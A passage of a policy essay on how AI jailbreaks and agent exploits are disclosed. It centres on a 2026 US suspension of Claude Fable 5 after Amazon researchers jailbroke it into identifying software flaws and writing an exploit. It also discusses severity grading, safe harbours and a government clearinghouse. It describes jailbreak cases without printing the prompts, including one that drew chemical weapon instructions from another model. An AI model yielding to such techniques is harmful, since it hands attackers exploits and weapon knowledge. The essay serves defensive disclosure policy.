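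If the process did cover jailbreaks, its criteria would nearly always favour telling the maker, partly because other people are likely to find the same techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. The government also has little need for a secret jailbreak when it can run an uncensored model. This weakens Hennessey's objection to disclosure without a fix, because even a partial fix is worth more than the little the government gives up.

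Agent exploits are a harder case. An exploit for a popular coding agent could give a spy agency access to a foreign government's files, but the same agent probably also runs inside American banks and hospitals. The process is meant to settle this kind of conflict, so the government should say publicly that agent exploits have to go through it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 case involved no sale. It began with a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models.

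| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI and security |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
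| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Some news aggregators wrongly date the return to 18 June.

The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy discussed the finding with the White House by phone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Jassy was in contact with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials then decided to restrict access, and Trump approved.

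The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Under US export rules, giving technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it shut out everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had, however, seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

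In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

The administration gave national security as its reason. It feared that hostile groups could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a news digest from The Executive Brief, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5, which supports part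 of Sacks's account.

The digest also relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If they were right, the government had a much better reason to act quickly. But the report relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear what evidence the officials had.

Amazon's position is known mostly from other people's accounts. Kahn found it unclear why the company had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, but that doesn't show whether it had wanted the model withdrawn.

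### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. The company reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had earlier said that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak, so the comparison was fair.

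Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that trying to block such work would only make the model less useful to defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

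The letter claims that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. Anthropic argues instead that Amazon's method didn't unlock those abilities in Fable 5. This claim is narrower and more convincing, because outsiders can test it by giving the same code to other models.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, which suggests that the government was right to think something could be done. Moussouris was right about the drawback, since the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The benefit is doubtful because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that it says could find the same flaws.

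Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the researchers had already considered the old ones strong enough, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline while Anthropic built new ones.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, an expert it chose, and security professionals who use such models at work. All of them had reasons to want Fable 5 back. But Amazon and the government also had the report, and neither has published evidence that the report revealed anything more dangerous.

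The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide within three days of the model's release. They couldn't be sure a method that worked on a few simple flaws would fail on harder ones. That could justify a short pause for testing. It doesn't explain why the order was based on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order also didn't cover the older models that could find the same flaws.

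### What the suspension does to incentives

Someone who reports a jailbreak to the model's maker normally expects a quiet fix and perhaps a reward. After June 2026, finders also know that telling the government could cause hundreds of millions of people to lose access to a product. Some honest researchers may now keep quiet to avoid this. A competitor or someone with a grudge may be more eager to report.

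The episode also makes an undisclosed jailbreak more valuable to the company whose model it affects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspension would cost a company $200 million, and that a jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing one if the government learns of it first. The company should be willing to pay up to $2 million to learn of it first, more than 40 times Anthropic's top bounty. A finder who understood this could demand far more than criminals would pay for the jailbreak, and might threaten to go to the government if the company refused.

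Once an AI company's shares are publicly traded, someone with a jailbreak could also profit by betting against them before reporting it. Bove notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing. Such a bet would resemble one of Böhme's exploit derivatives, but its payoff would depend as much on how officials reacted as on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

The suspension could also discourage companies from seeking independent advice. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris had worsened tensions, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If companies start choosing reviewers for their politics, the reviews will be less useful. Security experts also told Axios that AI companies might try to avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on.

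But the pressure has also had some good effects. When access to Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and said it was forming a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use the programme without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that finders may warn other companies. Anthropic's biology bounty involves much more secrecy, although biological weapons could do at least as much harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, which seems likely given the timing.

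### Grading jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic determines the level by adding up scores on four axes.

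| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools do as well | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
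| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which graders may raise if, for example, a fix would take a long time.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public and no other tool could detect it, the jailbreak would have scored high. A jailbreak that let a model find the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker would gain nothing.

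This is a sensible way to treat uplift, but the baseline rises when AI companies release more capable models. If every company allows its model to do something because its competitors' models already can, no jailbreak will count as a gain, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. Anthropic should say whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. If it does, a technique that works on every leading model could score zero on each of them.

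Adding the scores could also produce strange results. A public, easy and broad jailbreak that helps beginners slightly might outscore a secret one that helps experts a great deal. Graders could correct this by raising the secret jailbreak's level, but the result would then depend more on their judgment than on the formula.

The biggest problem is that companies would score jailbreaks of their own products. Anthropic's tests imply that the Amazon jailbreak provided no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. That score may well be correct, but Anthropic wrote the rule soon after the dispute and has good reason to prefer it. The ban on lowering a score doesn't help much if the company chose the original score. Amazon's part in developing the scale is a modest safeguard because Amazon reported the jailbreak, but it also sells Anthropic's models.

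Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often they overrule the expert. It would also help if several companies and outside experts graded the same set of jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If companies consistently scored jailbreaks of their own models lower than the other graders did, readers would know how much to discount those companies' scores.

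### Telling other companies

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks a coordination problem rather than one company's bug. But the confidentiality agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't clearly allow a finder to warn anyone else.

Many companies have no proper channel for receiving such a warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and refers users to the feedback buttons in its products, which provide no way to explain a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

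Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. A written report proves that the company knew about a danger, and a victim's lawyer could use it as evidence of negligence. This fear would be much weaker if a company that ignored a report faced greater liability than one that investigated it.

The software industry already has a process for sharing warnings. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has taken reports of flaws, passed them to all the affected makers, and published the details after an agreed delay. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange information, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share.

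They would eventually like an independent organisation to check finders' identities, grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and pay rewards. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might get work from such an organisation. The proposal is still good, because it would take the grading away from the companies and publish figures that nobody publishes now.

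Sharing a jailbreak more widely increases the risk of a leak. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking it before the others had fixed it, telling ten companies would carry a risk of nearly 10%. The organisation should therefore test which models are vulnerable and send the full technique only to their makers. It could send the other companies a general description. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the exact prompt should stay private even after the agreed delay, because no fix can reach the copies people already have.

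### Protecting testers

People who find a jailbreak may not report it if they fear a lawsuit or a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against people who test AI systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts for testing (a technical safe harbour). Longpre and colleagues (2025) combined legal protection with standard report forms and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected.

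Reporting a flaw can bring legal threats. In 2021, Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security flaw on a state website. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that existing safe harbours may not apply to people who look for jailbreaks, because the programmes that offer these protections often exclude jailbreaks.

A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, listed the anti-hacking statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and export controls among the laws that put security researchers at risk (CDT, 2017). It also saw a need for clear guidance on when research might draw prosecutors' attention. The Fable 5 order makes export controls a more immediate worry for testers who aren't American citizens.

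Criminals would claim to be testers if that kept their accounts open. Companies could limit this abuse by protecting only people who report what they find within a few days and stop using a technique once they have shown that it works. Honest testers could easily meet these conditions, but an account would become much less useful to someone who wanted to exploit a jailbreak for months.

Legal protection should help independent researchers most, especially those the private bounty programmes reject. It would have made no difference to Amazon's report, because a threat from Anthropic was never likely to silence Amazon.

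### The government's clearinghouse

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the ones that are found, and help distribute patches. The Treasury is in charge, working with the NSA and other agencies, and companies take part voluntarily.

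The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, but Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort through reports of them anyway, and Anthropic has promised to participate. When the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, the emphasis was still on fixing flaws in ordinary software, which could be useful but is different from fixing flaws in AI. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes a scheme for sharing and patching flaws that AI has discovered. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes AI developers exchanging information with companies that provide essential services.

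Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts doubted Gold Eagle could do even this as well as the government promised, though they thought it might help organisations decide what to patch first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it was unclear how the government would fund the clearinghouse, and warns that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in one place could attract attackers.

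The NSA's involvement is also a problem because the agency uses exploits and would learn of flaws while companies were still fixing them. This matters little for jailbreaks but a lot for agent exploits. Companies would have more reason to trust the clearinghouse if the government promised never to use anything it received there.

The same order invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It says that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to force a model off the market, so companies may doubt that any of these arrangements are fully voluntary.

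Earlier access might not have prevented the dispute either. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Amazon's researchers still found a jailbreak within days. It would probably have helped more to agree in advance on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension, and on who decides.

### Limits on brokers

Hennessey preferred export controls and strict regulation of the exploit market to limits on what the government may buy. The sanctions on Operation Zero show that such measures can reach a named firm, but they would be much less effective against forum members who sell sets of jailbreak instructions for $30 under false names. Agent exploits are a better target for regulation, since brokers and their government customers have more reason to want them than jailbreaks.

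A ban on trading jailbreaks might close legal contests and bounty platforms, which also pay for jailbreaks and pass them on, while leaving criminal markets running. A better rule would let anyone buy a jailbreak or an agent exploit as long as they told the maker of the affected system within a short, fixed time. Gray Swan could easily comply, because it already gives participating companies the attacks on their own models. Operation Zero's customers pay for exploits that the makers don't know about, so it could not comply.
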